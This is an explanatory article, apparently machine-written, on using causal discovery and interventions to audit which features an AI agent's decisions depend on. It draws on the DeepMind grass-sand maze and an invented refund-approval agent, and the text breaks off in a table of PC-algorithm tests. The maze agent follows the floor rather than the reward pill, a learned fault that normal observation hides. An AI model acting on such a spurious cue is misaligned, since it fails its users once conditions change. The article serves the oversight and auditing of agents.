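# Using causal discovery to find what an AI agent's decisions depend on

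## Why observing an agent does not show what its choices depend on

Causal discovery is a family of statistical methods that infer cause-and-effect relations from data. *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (Averin, Moysiadis and Katakis, 2026) describes its uses in biology and medicine, where researchers want to know which genes regulate which others, or whether a treatment helps patients recover or is merely given to patients who were likely to recover anyway. The same methods can help audit an AI agent. In AI, an agent is a system that repeatedly takes in observations and acts on them, such as a program that plays a game, steers a robot or carries out office tasks on a computer. Its policy is the rule, usually learned, that it uses to turn what it has observed into an action or a probability of each action.

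The auditor wants to know which features of a situation the policy responds to, because those features determine what the agent will do when the situation changes. A learned policy is usually a large neural network whose parameters are hard to interpret, so the auditor works mostly from behaviour. Observational data are records of the agent in its normal situation, and interventional data are records made while the auditor sets some of the features. Observational data are easier to collect and far more plentiful, but sometimes the auditor cannot tell from them at all which features the policy responds to.

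### The grass-sand experiment

Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, built a very small case of this at the AI company DeepMind. Their agents live in a T-shaped maze on a grid. An agent walks up the stem and turns left or right, and a reward pill lies at one of the two ends. Reaching either end finishes the run. The floor of the maze is either grass or sand, and in the normal version of the maze the floor and the pill always go together: grass means that the pill is on the left, sand that it is on the right. (The paper's prose has the pairing the other way round, but its reported probabilities fit only this one. Nothing in the argument turns on it.)

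The researchers used reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward, to train two agents with the same network design. Agent A trained only on the two normal mazes, while agent B trained on all four combinations of floor and pill location. Agent A could earn reward by following either cue, so nothing in its training favoured the pill over the floor.

To tell the agents apart, the researchers picked one of the normal mazes at random, put the agent at the start, and then decided at random whether to move the pill to the other end. In a separate test, they randomised the floor in the same way. The table shows how often each agent made the turn named in the second column, estimated from 1,000 runs. The notation do(R = left) means that the experimenter put the pill on the left rather than finding it there.

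| Situation | Turn | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pill observed on the left | left | 0.996 | 0.996 |
| Pill observed on the right | right | 0.987 | 0.996 |
| Pill set to the left, do(R = left) | left | 0.536 | 0.996 |
| Pill set to the right, do(R = right) | right | 0.473 | 0.996 |
| Floor set to grass, do(F = grass) | left | 0.996 | 0.515 |
| Floor set to sand, do(F = sand) | right | 0.987 | 0.497 |

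Both agents reach the pill in more than 98% of normal runs, so someone who only watched them would think both were good at collecting pills. When the pill's location no longer depends on the floor, agent A finds it in only 53.6% of runs, while agent B still finds it in 99.6%. The floor rows show that agent A now turns according to the floor exactly as often as it turned towards the pill in normal runs. Agent B's turns match the floor only about half the time, because the pill is now equally likely to be at either end whatever the floor. Déletang and colleagues give no confidence intervals, but the 46-point gap between the agents' success rates is many times larger than the few percentage points of error expected from 1,000 runs.

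The arithmetic behind the table is short, and it locates the problem. Read the vertical bar as "given". The probability that an observer sees is

P(turn left | pill left) = P(turn left | grass, pill left) × P(grass | pill left) + P(turn left | sand, pill left) × P(sand | pill left)

and the probability under intervention is

P(turn left | do(pill left)) = P(turn left | grass, pill left) × P(grass) + P(turn left | sand, pill left) × P(sand).

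The second line is the adjustment formula, which differs from the observer's formula only in its weights. In normal mazes a pill on the left always comes with grass, so the observer's formula puts all its weight on the grass term and none on the sand term. The adjustment formula weights each floor by how common it is overall, about one half. Wherever the pill is, agent A goes left 99.6% of the time on grass and about 1.3% of the time on sand, which averages to 0.50, close to the reported 0.536. For agent B both terms are 0.996, so the weights make no difference.

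The sand term, P(turn left | sand, pill left), describes a maze that never occurs in normal running, so logging more runs would not help estimate it. The formula cannot replace the experiment here, because the value of this term has to come from the experiment.

### Causal graphs and interventions

In a causal graph, an arrow from X to Y means that X directly affects Y, and X is called a parent of Y. The graph that Déletang and colleagues drew for the maze has four variables: the pill's location R, the floor F, the end T that the agent reaches, and C, which stands for whatever process matches floors to pills. Arrows run from C to R and from C to F. The arrows from R to T and from F to T are in dispute, and auditing this agent means finding out which of them exist. R and F are the candidate variables, the features that the auditor suspects the policy depends on.

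C is a hidden common cause, an unrecorded variable that affects two recorded ones and makes them correlated. This is also called hidden confounding. Grass and a pill on the left occur together because one process determined both, not because the grass makes the pill appear there.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) defines the arrows by experiment, so that X is a parent of Y if changing X changes Y while all the other variables are held fixed from outside at at least one combination of values. Whether X affects Y directly therefore depends on which variables are on the list. The floor affects the agent's turn through pixels and network activations, so if an auditor added those to the list, a chain of arrows would replace the single arrow from F to T.

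An intervention sets a variable from outside, overriding its usual causes, while everything else works as before. On the graph, this removes the arrows that point into that variable. When the experimenter flips a coin to place the pill, the arrow from C to R disappears, and the pill's position is no longer correlated with the floor. Any remaining correlation between the pill and the turn must come from the pill's effect on the turn, which is the arrow from R to T. Randomised medical trials rely on the same reasoning.

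Observing a variable and setting it can give different results even when every combination of values occurs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a woman who has a potassium deficiency on a fifth of her days. On those days she eats a banana with probability 0.9 and gets a migraine with probability 0.9; on other days each probability is 0.1. Bananas do not cause her migraines. Yet she gets a migraine on about 65% of the days when she eats a banana and on about 12% of the days when she does not. If someone else decided whether she ate a banana, she would get a migraine on 26% of days whether she ate one or not.

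An analyst with records of the deficiency could calculate the 26% without an experiment, using the adjustment formula (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8). If nobody had recorded the deficiency, the analyst would have only the 65% and the 12%, and the banana would appear responsible for the difference. Logs may therefore be insufficient for an auditor because they lack a variable or because they lack a combination of values. The maze's logs record both the floor and the pill, but they are insufficient because some combinations of the two are missing.

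### The assumptions that connect graphs to data

Discovery algorithms work from patterns of conditional independence. Two variables are independent given a third if, once the third is known, learning one gives no further information about the other. Bananas and migraines are independent given the deficiency because, among days with the deficiency, migraines are equally common with or without a banana.

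Under the Markov condition, a graph implies that each variable, given its parents, is independent of every variable that is not downstream of it. In the maze, someone who knows the floor and the pill's location can't predict the agent's turn any better by also learning C. A graphical rule called d-separation extends this to any two variables and any set of others. The two variables are independent given the set if every path between them is blocked. A variable in the set blocks a path if the arrows on the path run through it in one direction or both point away from it. If two arrows on the path converge on a variable, that variable blocks the path unless the set includes it or something downstream of it.

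Faithfulness, the converse of the Markov condition, assumes that every independence in the data reflects the structure of the graph, and that none results from effects cancelling out or from coincidence. Discovery needs this assumption because it infers missing arrows from independences, while the Markov condition lets an analyst infer independences from missing arrows.

The Markov condition deserves more trust than faithfulness. Kugler, Henckel and Weichwald (2026), in *Causal discovery needs explicit epistemic standards*, point out that the Markov condition holds by construction if a causal model with independent noise terms generated the data, although assuming this is a substantial commitment. The condition can fail in practice when the recorded variables are too coarse, for instance when a log records only whether a common cause was "high" or "low". Faithfulness is not guaranteed even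 if such a model generated the data. It is usually defended on the grounds that, in linear models, the parameter values that violate it have measure zero, so a violation would need an exact coincidence. But Kugler and colleagues note that mechanistic systems violate it quite naturally. The normal maze does too. Once either the pill or the floor is known, the other adds nothing to a prediction of the turn, so an algorithm that relied on both independences would delete both arrows and report that the turn depends on neither.

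### Why several graphs fit the same data

Even with both assumptions in place and unlimited observational data, the data may not single out one graph. Take three variables in which X and Y are related, but independent given Z. Averin and colleagues list three graphs with exactly this pattern:

- X → Z → Y
- X ← Z ← Y
- X ← Z → Y

X may cause Y through Z, Y may cause X through Z, or Z may cause both. No test of independence can distinguish these three causal graphs, so they belong to the same Markov equivalence class. Graphs in the same class always connect the same variables and differ only in the direction of some arrows.

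Converging arrows, X → Z ← Y, leave a different pattern in the data. X and Y are independent, but they become related once one takes Z into account. *cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) illustrates this with a blood test. A large breakfast and diabetes both raise blood glucose, and in this example they are unrelated. But among patients with the same high reading, those who ate little are more likely to be diabetic, since breakfast does not explain the result. Such patterns let an algorithm work out the direction of some arrows from observation alone.

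How much ambiguity remains depends on the graph. Kugler and colleagues simulated systems of 50 variables. When the variables formed a single chain with no converging arrows, the equivalence class had 50 members, and the algorithm they tested found the right connections but chose their directions at random. In their randomly generated graphs, the classes were small and few directions were left undetermined.

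Someone auditing an agent at least knows the direction of any arrow between the pill and the turn. The situation comes before the action, so the arrow can only run from the pill to the turn. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a theorem by the computer scientist Judea Pearl that observation identifies the graph uniquely if four conditions hold: only earlier variables can cause later ones; there are no hidden common causes; the data satisfy the Markov condition, and the graph contains no superfluous arrows; and every possible combination of values has a nonzero probability. So watching an agent can reveal what its choices depend on when these conditions hold.

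The maze does not meet the last condition, because two of its four combinations of floor and pill never occur. As a result, three graphs that are consistent with time order fit the logs equally well: one in which only the floor affects the turn, one in which only the pill does, and one in which both do.

This failure is likely to be common in audits of learned policies, as agent A illustrates. Agent A could learn the wrong cue because grass was paired with left in its training, and the same pairing hides the mistake in its logs. When an agent runs in conditions like those of its training, its logs tend to be least informative about the features that training failed to separate.

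### What an auditor wants from discovery algorithms

Constraint-based discovery infers a graph by testing which variables are independent given which others. The standard example is the PC algorithm, which starts with every pair of variables connected and removes a connection whenever it finds the pair independent given some set of the other variables. It then identifies where arrows converge on the same variable and uses this to work out the directions of as many other connections as it can. Averin and colleagues consider transparency the method's main advantage, because each missing connection can be traced to a particular test that someone can check. However, a test with too little data may miss a real dependence, and the algorithm then deletes a real arrow. They think the method's most fragile assumption in practice is that the tests are accurate.

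Score-based discovery instead treats each possible graph as a competing model of the data. It scores each graph, rewarding fit and penalising complexity, and searches for the one with the best balance. Without the penalty, the search would connect everything to everything, because an additional arrow never makes the fit worse. No single test decides whether an arrow stays. Equivalence is still a limit. *Extremely Greedy Equivalence Search* (2025), which develops one such method, takes the equivalence class as the target of the search and notes that going further requires special data, such as interventions, or assumptions about the form of the distribution.

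An auditor needs only a list of the action's parents, which are the variables the policy uses, and a warning about any it should not use, rather than a full graph. The relations among floors, pills and maze generators matter only where they make those parents harder to identify. Agent A's only listed parent is the floor, so its policy uses an irrelevant feature and ignores the pill, which it should use. For a hiring agent, the warning might concern an applicant's sex, or a postcode that stands in for ethnicity.

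The grass-sand experiment does not by itself show how to get such a list. Moving the pill revealed that agent A was not following it, but not what the agent was following instead, which Déletang and colleagues remark can be much harder to find out. In their maze, a person could spot the floor's role by eye, but they did not expect this to be possible in general, and they left open how to automate the search. Discovery algorithms are one candidate, since they can examine many variables at once and identify which are worth testing in an experiment.

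Feature-importance methods assign each input of a model a share of the credit for its output. Many build on Shapley values, which average how much the expected output changes when an input is added to those already considered. But Sarpong and Commey (2026) observe in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that most attribution methods measure association relative to some reference distribution, not what would happen if someone intervened on the input.

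*Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) describes a case structured almost like the maze. Two inputs share a common cause, and the model outputs the first and ignores the second. Suppose that each input is 0 or 1 with equal probability, that the two match 90% of the time, and that both are now 1. A Shapley score that fills in missing inputs from observed correlations gives 0.3 to the input that the model uses and 0.2 to the one that it ignores. If the two always match, as the floor and the pill do, each gets 0.25. In a simulation in *Decorrelated feature importance from local sample weighting* (2025), a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) even gave its highest importance scores to noise features when the correlations among the features were uneven.

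One version of the Shapley score sets inputs independently instead of inferring them, and it gives the ignored input zero, which is the right answer for an audit. It works because setting the inputs is already a small experiment on the model. But as *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) explains, it also feeds the model combinations of inputs unlike any in its data. Interventions on an agent have the same drawback. A grass maze with the pill on the right was new to agent A, so what the agent does there is informative about its policy only if the auditor has decided that unfamiliar situations of this kind should count.

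## Defining dependence and choosing the variables and interventions

Before running any algorithm, an auditor has to decide what it means for a policy to depend on something, which features to consider, and how to set their values. These decisions can change the answer as much as the choice of algorithm does. We illustrate the differences with a running example, an invented agent small enough to work out by hand.

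### The refund agent

An online shop uses an agent to approve or refuse refund requests. The three candidate variables each equal 0 or 1. F is 1 if the customer reports a fault, V is 1 if the order was expensive, and T is 1 if the message has an angry tone. The agent's policy is as follows.

| Request | Probability of approval |
|---|---|
| Fault reported, cheap order | 0.9 |
| Fault reported, expensive order | 0.5 |
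| No fault reported | 0.1 |

Tone has no effect on the agent's decision. Half of all requests report a fault and half concern expensive orders, and the two are independent. But customers with a faulty product tend to be angry, so 80% of the requests that report a fault have an angry tone, compared with 20% of the others.

In the logs, tone looks important. Since faults are as common as non-faults, 80% of angry messages report a fault and so do 20% of calm ones. The agent approves 70% of fault requests, averaging over cheap and expensive orders, and 10% of the rest. So

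P(approve | T = 1) = 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.58

P(approve | T = 0) = 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.22.

If the auditor sets the tone by coin flip, angry and calm messages report faults equally often, and the gap disappears:

P(approve | do(T = 1)) = P(approve | do(T = 0)) = 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.40.

Unlike the maze's logs, these logs contain every combination of values. The rarest combinations, such as a calm message reporting a fault on a cheap order, each make up 5% of requests. As in the banana example, an auditor could therefore calculate the 0.40 with the adjustment formula, without an experiment, but only if the logs include F.

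### Direct dependence

Write π(a | x, c) for the probability that the policy takes action a when candidate variable X has the value x and all the other candidates have the values c. The policy depends directly on X if there are two values x and x′, a setting c of the other candidates, and an action a for which

π(a | x, c) ≠ π(a | x′, c).

*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013) uses essentially this condition to define a controlled direct effect. Pearl compares outcomes in a single case, but for an agent that acts partly at random, we have to compare probabilities. The definition applies to the agent's current policy and doesn't cover whether the agent would adapt if its environment worked differently.

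The refund agent's decision depends directly on F, because a fault report raises the probability of approval from 0.1 to 0.9 when the order is cheap. It also depends directly on V, because when a fault is reported, the probability falls from 0.9 for a cheap order to 0.5 for an expensive one. V makes no difference when no fault is reported, but direct dependence only requires a difference in one setting of the other variables. T makes no difference in any of the four settings of F and V, so the action's parents are F and V.

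Establishing a dependence is much easier than ruling one out. A single pair of settings proves that V matters, but ruling out T takes all four comparisons. With 20 other yes-or-no variables, it would take more than a million. An auditor who concludes that the agent does not use a variable is therefore nearly always describing the settings they tried and assuming that the others would give the same result.

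An effect in one setting, even an unusual one, should be enough to establish dependence. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when treated with a certain drug, and for whom the drug works only in combination with aspirin. If we hold aspirin at the level the patient takes without treatment, which is none, the drug does nothing, which Pearl calls a natural direct effect of zero. If we give the patient aspirin either way, the drug works, so the controlled direct effect is not zero. Similarly, an agent could ignore a variable in every ordinary request but respond to it when some other variable takes a rare value. An auditor worried about rare conditions should prefer the controlled direct effect, since the natural one would miss this dependence.

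The definition doesn't specify which settings c are allowed. If only the two normal mazes of the grass-sand experiment counted, no two settings would differ in the floor alone or in the pill alone, so by the definition agent A would depend on neither. The auditor therefore has to state a set of admissible settings, and a finding of dependence or independence holds relative to that set.

### Total effects, average effects and thresholds

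A variable's total effect includes its effects through other variables. In Pearl's example of hiring discrimination, sex or race might affect an applicant's qualifications and, through them, the hiring decision. The legal question concerns only the direct effect. In a ruling Pearl quotes, the court asks whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race and everything else had been the same.

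Suppose a second refund agent looks only at tone, approving 90% of angry requests and 10% of calm ones. It doesn't depend directly on F. But if faults make customers more likely to be angry, then sending someone a faulty product raises the probability of approval from 0.26 to 0.74. A direct cause can also have no overall effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes a variable that affects an outcome both directly and through an intermediate variable, with the two effects cancelling exactly. Changing only the first variable doesn't change the outcome. Its direct effect appears only when the experimenter also holds the intermediate variable fixed.

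The effect an auditor measures depends on where they intervene. Editing the fault report in a finished message leaves the tone unchanged, so it isolates the direct effect. Shipping faulty products to randomly chosen customers would measure the total effect.

An average effect depends on the situations that go into the average. Conjoint experiments, in which researchers randomise several attributes of a profile and ask people to choose between profiles, usually estimate an average marginal component effect. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) defines this as the change in the probability of choosing a profile when one attribute changes, averaged over the joint distribution of the others. For the refund agent, an expensive order lowers the probability of approval by 0.40 when the customer reports a fault and has no effect otherwise. The average reduction is therefore 0.20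 at a shop where half of requests report a fault and 0.02 at a shop where 5% do, although the agent's policy is identical. *Reframing Population-Adjusted Indirect Comparisons as a Transportability Problem* (2026) makes the same point about medicines, where an effect estimated in one trial population may not apply in another if it varies between patients.

An average effect can be zero even when the decision depends on the variable. If an angry tone raised the approval probability by 0.05 for requests that report a fault and lowered it by 0.05 for the rest, randomising the tone would show no average effect at a shop where half the requests report a fault. *Enhancing Causal Effect Estimation with Diffusion-Generated Data* (2025) warns more generally that a direct effect of zero shows that an arrow is missing only if further restrictions hold.

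The table compares the three variables of the original refund agent. Each entry is the change in approval probability when the variable goes from 0 to 1.

| Variable | Change seen in the logs | Average change when the auditor sets it | Largest change with the others held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault (F) | +0.60 | +0.60 | +0.80 |
| Expensive order (V) | −0.20 | −0.20 | −0.40 |
| Angry tone (T) | +0.36 | 0 | 0 |

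Someone who ranked the variables by their association with approval would put tone, which the agent ignores, above order value, which it uses.

Finally, the definition counts any difference, however small. A neural network that computes probabilities from many inputs will usually give nearly all of them some influence, so almost every candidate would strictly be a parent. An auditor who sees only actions also could not confirm such small effects. Distinguishing an approval rate of 0.40 from one of 0.41 takes about 38,000 trials at each value, if the auditor accepts a 5% false-alarm rate and wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Distinguishing 0.9 from 0.5 takes fewer than 20. In practice, the auditor can choose a threshold, say 0.05, and ask whether any admissible setting gives a difference at least that large. Applying the threshold to the average difference instead of the largest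 can change the result. At the shop with few faults, the largest difference for order value is 0.40 and the average is 0.02, so order value passes only if the threshold applies to the largest.

A shop that wants to forecast next month's refunds needs average effects over next month's requests, but direct dependence is better for predicting behaviour under new conditions. Pearl illustrates this with a contraceptive pill that may cause thrombosis but also prevents pregnancies, which cause thrombosis too. The pill's total effect varies with how likely the women are to become pregnant, while its direct effect is a stable biological relationship that carries over from one society to another. An agent's direct dependences also carry over to new conditions, as long as its policy stays the same.

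### Levels of access

With logs alone, the auditor can study only the situations that occurred. These are enough for the refund agent if the logs include F, but not for the maze.

Often the auditor can also run some experiments. Someone testing the refund agent from outside can submit requests with chosen wording and choose what to order, but can't rewrite a customer's account history or decide what the shop's fraud-detection system reports. The variables the auditor can set are safe from confounding. For the others, the auditor still has to rely on the logs and combine them with the experimental data.

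An auditor has the most complete access in a simulator where they can set every input. Déletang and colleagues used a simulator that can rewind a run to any point, change the state of the world or of the agent's memory, and continue from there as a new branch. *System Design for Digital Experimentation and Explanation Generation* (Tosch, 2020) describes a similar tool, Toybox, which reimplements Atari games so that an experimenter can export the complete state of a game as text, edit it and resume play. The experimenter can also fix the random seed and replay the same run with a single change, so any difference that follows is due to that change. If the agent has randomness of its own that the experimenter can't fix, Tosch instead compares how often the outcome occurs with and without the change.

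When the auditor has full control over the variables, finding the parents of an action amounts to testing a function. No hidden common cause can influence a variable that the auditor sets, and the direction of the arrows is known in advance. For the refund agent, the auditor can run all eight combinations of F, V and T enough times to see which of them affect the action. The remaining difficulties are that the number of combinations doubles with each additional yes-or-no variable and that the agent's actions vary randomly. These are problems of search and sampling, which a causal graph does little to solve.

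Discovery algorithms are therefore most useful where control is partial. Control is partial more often than it seems, because candidate variables are often coarse descriptions of what the agent receives. The refund agent receives text, which has no separate setting for T. An auditor with a perfect simulator can replace one message with another, but thousands of messages count as angry, and they differ in length, vocabulary and many other ways. Experiments that vary an attribute in a language model's prompt face the same difficulty.

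### Choosing the variables

Halpern and Hitchcock (2011), in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, argue that no set of variables is uniquely correct. But once someone has chosen a set, the world determines which equations describe the effects of intervening on those variables. So the choice is partly subjective but still open to criticism, since a bad one leads to wrong, ambiguous or incomplete predictions.

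The auditor should be able to set each variable without logically fixing another. Halpern and Hitchcock give the example of a model with one variable for whether Martha says "hello" and another for whether she says it loudly. Setting the first to no and the second to yes is meaningless. *Causal Models with Constraints* (Beckers, Halpern and Hitchcock, 2023) lists further cases, such as the same weight in pounds and in kilograms, or total cholesterol and the types of cholesterol that add up to it.

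Such ties between variables can hide real dependences in an audit. Suppose the candidates include the item price, the shipping cost and their total. With shipping and the total held fixed, the item price cannot change, and the same goes for the other two. There are then no pairs to compare, so under the definition the agent uses none of the three, even if it decides on item price alone. Beckers and colleagues keep such variables in one model by adding explicit constraints and an operation that disconnects a variable from its usual equation. An auditor can usually drop the total instead.

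An order's total is determined by its parts, but when the agent reads these numbers from a document, an auditor can print a different total. Defining the variable as the number the document displays lets the auditor set it independently of the parts, though the agent then sees an invoice that doesn't add up.

A variable's possible values must be chosen as carefully as the variable itself. Halpern and Hitchcock imagine a stuck door that opens only if given a solid push and has an alarm that any push sets off. A variable recording whether someone gave a solid push is enough to explain whether the door opens, but not whether the alarm sounds. Explaining both requires a variable that distinguishes no push, a normal push and a solid push. Similarly, if V records whether an order cost more than €100 but the agent's behaviour changes at €500, the effect of setting V to 1 will depend on whether the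 auditor picks a price of €150 or €900.

A variable that is too coarse can also merge causes with different effects. The standard example is again cholesterol. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (2017) describes how researchers assigned patients to diets that changed their total cholesterol and got seemingly conflicting results for heart disease. Total cholesterol combines LDL, which is harmful, with HDL, which is protective, so the result depended on which one the diet changed. In a simplified version in *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (2025), no model can represent the effect of raising total cholesterol, because the same intervention would have to give two different probabilities of heart disease, 0.9 and 0.1.

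The refund agent gives the same two numbers. Suppose the shop logs only how many flags a request has, with one flag for a reported fault and one for an expensive order. A request with one flag could be a fault on a cheap order, which the agent approves with probability 0.9, or an expensive order with no fault, which it approves with probability 0.1. The effect of setting the number of flags to one therefore depends on which flag the auditor sets.

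Discovery algorithms don't detect this problem by themselves. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) uses another version of the cholesterol example. Total cholesterol and heart disease are correlated, so any graph that fits the data must have an arrow between them, but the paper argues that neither direction correctly predicts the interventions' effects. *Causal discovery on vector-valued variables and consistency-guided aggregation* (2025) similarly objects to the common practice of averaging many measurements into one variable before running discovery, because theory doesn't guarantee that the graph of the averages corresponds to the graph of the original variables.

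Very fine descriptions can make a search waste time on irrelevant attributes. Toybox's version of Breakout, a game in which a player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks, has more than 1,500 attributes that an experimenter can vary. The 108 bricks have nine each, so a search that picks attributes at random mostly tests bricks, few of which matter to what the agent does next. Tosch lets users exclude attributes and define composite variables, such as the horizontal distance between ball and paddle. To set this distance, the program picks the ball or the paddle at random, gives it a new horizontal position, then places the other at the required distance. The same distance can therefore occur at many places on the screen. The place shouldn't matter to a simple agent that always moves towards the ball, but it might matter to one that aims at particular bricks.

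Tosch remarks that a composite variable is a poor choice if different ways of setting it are not equivalent. An auditor can check for this by setting the same value in several ways and comparing the results. Suppose ten angry versions of a message all report the same fault on the same order. If their approval rates clearly differ, the auditor's definition of tone is too coarse, because the agent is responding to something that varies among the ten.

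### Memory and repeated steps

So far the agent has made one decision about one situation, but most agents act repeatedly and remember. In the model Déletang and colleagues use, the agent's memory at each step depends on its previous memory and the new observation, and its action depends only on its memory at that step. Anything the agent has observed since the start of the run may therefore affect what it does now.

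The auditor should usually leave the memory state off the list of candidates and give each observed variable a time index, so that "fault reported in the first message" and "fault reported in the third message" are separate candidates. If memory were on the list, it would be the action's only parent, because nothing else in this model makes any difference once memory is held fixed. That result would be true but wouldn't show the auditor which observations matter. The auditor should also start each trial with the memory in the same state, because anything left over from earlier trials would act as an unrecorded variable.

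When an agent acts over several steps, an early message can also affect the final decision indirectly, through what the agent does in between. If a customer reports a fault in the first message, the agent may ask for a photo, and the decision may then depend on the photo. Changing the first message and comparing the final decisions therefore measures a total effect, which includes the effect of asking for the photo. To isolate the direct effect, the auditor has to keep the later messages the same in both versions, even though this will make some conversations odd because the customer's replies won't match the agent's requests.

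The timing of an intervention also matters. Tosch considers an agent in Breakout that hits the ball with the centre of its paddle, and asks what would have made it miss. One step before the hit, the paddle was already under the ball, so the agent would have hit it whatever it did. A change that causes a miss at this point shows how the game works but nothing about the agent. Tosch's program, AutoExp, starts just before the outcome and doubles the distance back in time until a change alters the result. Tosch acknowledges that these growing jumps can skip the critical moment.

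### How interventions go wrong

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry gives four conditions for a clean intervention on X, when the question is whether X causes Y:

- The intervention alone determines the value of X.
- It does not affect Y by any route that bypasses X.
- It does not itself result from something that affects Y by another route.
- It leaves the other causes of Y unchanged, apart from any that lie between X and Y.

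The entry's example of a failure is a drug trial with a placebo effect. Giving patients the drug makes them expect to recover, and the expectation helps them even though the drug itself does nothing.

Rewriting text can easily break the second condition. Suppose an auditor rewrites refund requests to sound angry, and the new wording adds a complaint that the agent mistakes for a fault report to a quarter of the requests that report no fault. The share of angry requests that appear to report a fault rises from 50% to 62.5%, and their approval rate rises from 0.40 to 0.475. The auditor would attribute this increase of 7.5 percentage points to tone, even though the agent ignores tone. People or a separate model should independently check the edited messages to confirm that the tone changed and the other candidate variables did not.

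Breaking the third condition brings back the confounding that the experiment was meant to remove. If the auditor mostly adds anger to messages that report a fault, perhaps because it sounds more natural there, tone and fault are correlated again. The auditor can prevent this by flipping a coin to decide which messages to edit.

In a simulator, an edit may also fail to last. Tosch gives a hypothetical case in which the game recalculates the ball's direction from its velocity at every step, which would undo an edit to the direction alone. The agent would then appear to ignore the direction because the game had reset it. Tosch suggests comparing the edited and unedited runs one step later. If fewer attributes differ than the experimenter changed, the game has overwritten part of the edit, and if more differ, the edit has spread to other variables.

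An intervention can satisfy all four conditions and still create an input unlike any the agent has encountered. Tosch, drawing on work by Kaleigh Clary, distinguishes states the agent reaches by its own play, states some other agent could reach, and states no agent would reach but that are still meaningful, such as a Breakout wall with an impossible pattern of missing bricks. A competent player should be able to handle such a wall, so an agent's failure on it is informative. But automated sampling can also produce combinations of values that make little sense. By default, AutoExp samples new values according to how often each occurs overall, ignoring the rest of the situation, and Tosch notes that this only approximates the right distribution.

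How much to trust such results depends on the purpose of the audit. As the maze example shows, sometimes only unfamiliar inputs can separate two explanations. But a network's response to an input far from its training data may be arbitrary and irrelevant to what it does in practice. An auditor can at least report the dependences that appear in logged situations separately from those that appear only in new ones.

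### Learning an agent's model by asking it to act

*Learning Causal Models of Autonomous Agents using Interventions* (Verma and Srivastava, 2021) describes a method that makes most of these choices explicit. Its motivating example is a truck-driving robot whose logs contain only trips that start from blue locations. A program that learns from the logs may conclude that the robot can drive only from blue locations. Discarding features that never change would avoid this mistake, unless the robot's world also includes an action that repaints the locations. Logs can also fail to show real requirements. If every recorded trip stayed within one city, the logs don't show whether a trip's start and end have to be in the same city.

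The user supplies a vocabulary of yes-or-no statements, such as "the truck is at this location", and the agent supplies the names of its actions. The aim is to learn each action's preconditions, which must hold before the agent can carry it out, and its effects. For each action, a statement can be required to be true, required to be false or irrelevant as a precondition, and the action can make it true, make it false or leave it unchanged. Two of these nine combinations are pointless because the action requires what it brings about, which leaves seven. Even a problem with only two actions and five statements therefore has 7¹⁰, or about 280 million, possible models.

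The search procedure comes from *Asking the Right Questions* (Verma, Marpally and Srivastava, 2019). It considers one detail at a time, for instance whether being in a blue location is a precondition for driving. It then looks for a starting state and a sequence of actions for which two of the candidate models predict different results, and has the agent carry out the sequence in a simulator. The agent's response is the number of steps it completed and the state it ended in. The procedure discards any partial model that is inconsistent with the response, along with every complete model that would have extended it, so it doesn't have to examine all 280 million models.

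Each query intervenes on the starting state to reveal the actions' preconditions, and on the actions to reveal their effects. Verma and Srivastava represent the result as a graph with a copy of each variable for every time step, plus a variable for whether each action is possible at that step. They prove that the learned model contains exactly the causal relations of the agent's true model if the agent behaves deterministically, its behaviour does not change over time, the whole state is observable, and the vocabulary can express the true model.

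The researchers tested the method on ten standard planning problems, using agents whose true models they knew, and it recovered the correct models. It needed 17 queries for the smallest problem, which had three actions and five statements, and 535 for one with ten actions and 100 statements. It also worked in two simulated environments that report states as images, once the researchers had written classifiers to turn the images into statements. A competing program, FAMA, learned from random sequences of three actions. It sometimes got close to the correct model sooner, but its accuracy kept fluctuating as it received more data. The comparison suggests that choosing experiments works better than collecting random ones, although the two programs also differ in how they learn.

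For an audit of decisions, the main limitation is that the method shows what an agent can do, not what it would choose. The robot drives because the query instructs it to, and the model represents when driving is possible. Someone who wants to know why the robot takes one route over another has to let it choose and treat the choice as the outcome.

The other limitation is the assumption that the agent behaves deterministically. The refund agent approves half of the requests that report a fault on an expensive order, so the same query can get different answers. A procedure that discards a model after one contradictory answer could therefore discard the correct model. For such an agent, the auditor has to repeat each trial and test statistically whether two approval rates differ.

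## Finding dependences with independence tests

To test whether a decision depends on one feature of a request, an auditor who has only logs can compare requests that happen to share the other features, but cannot hold those features fixed. Constraint-based discovery uses statistical tests to make many such comparisons and infers the arrows of a causal graph from the results.

### The PC algorithm on the refund agent's logs

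Colombo and Maathuis (2012), in *Order-independent constraint-based causal structure learning*, describe the PC algorithm in detail. It assumes faithfulness and no hidden common causes.

The algorithm starts with a link between every pair of variables. It tests each pair for independence, first across all records, then among records that agree on one other variable, then on two, and so on. These other variables are the conditioning set. If a pair is independent given some set, the algorithm deletes the link and stores that set as the pair's separating set. It draws conditioning sets only from variables that still have a link to one of the pair. This is enough because, when no arrow connects two variables, the parents of one of them always separate the pair.

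The refund agent's logs contain a fault report (F), an expensive order (V), an angry tone (T) and the decision (A). The table shows the decisive tests, calculated with exact probabilities as if the logs were unlimited.

| Pair | Given | Comparison | Link |
|---|---|---|---|
| F and V | nothing | 50% of orders are expensive with or without a fault | delete |
| V and T | nothing | 50% of messages are angry for cheap and expensive orders | delete |
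| F and T | nothing | 80% of messages are angry with a fault, 20% without | keep |
| F and A | nothing | 70% approval with a fault, 10% without | keep |
| V and A | nothing | 30% approval for expensive orders, 50% for cheap ones | keep |
| T and A | nothing | 58% approval for angry messages, 22% for calm ones | keep |
| T and A | F | 70% for both tones with a fault, 10% for both without | delete |

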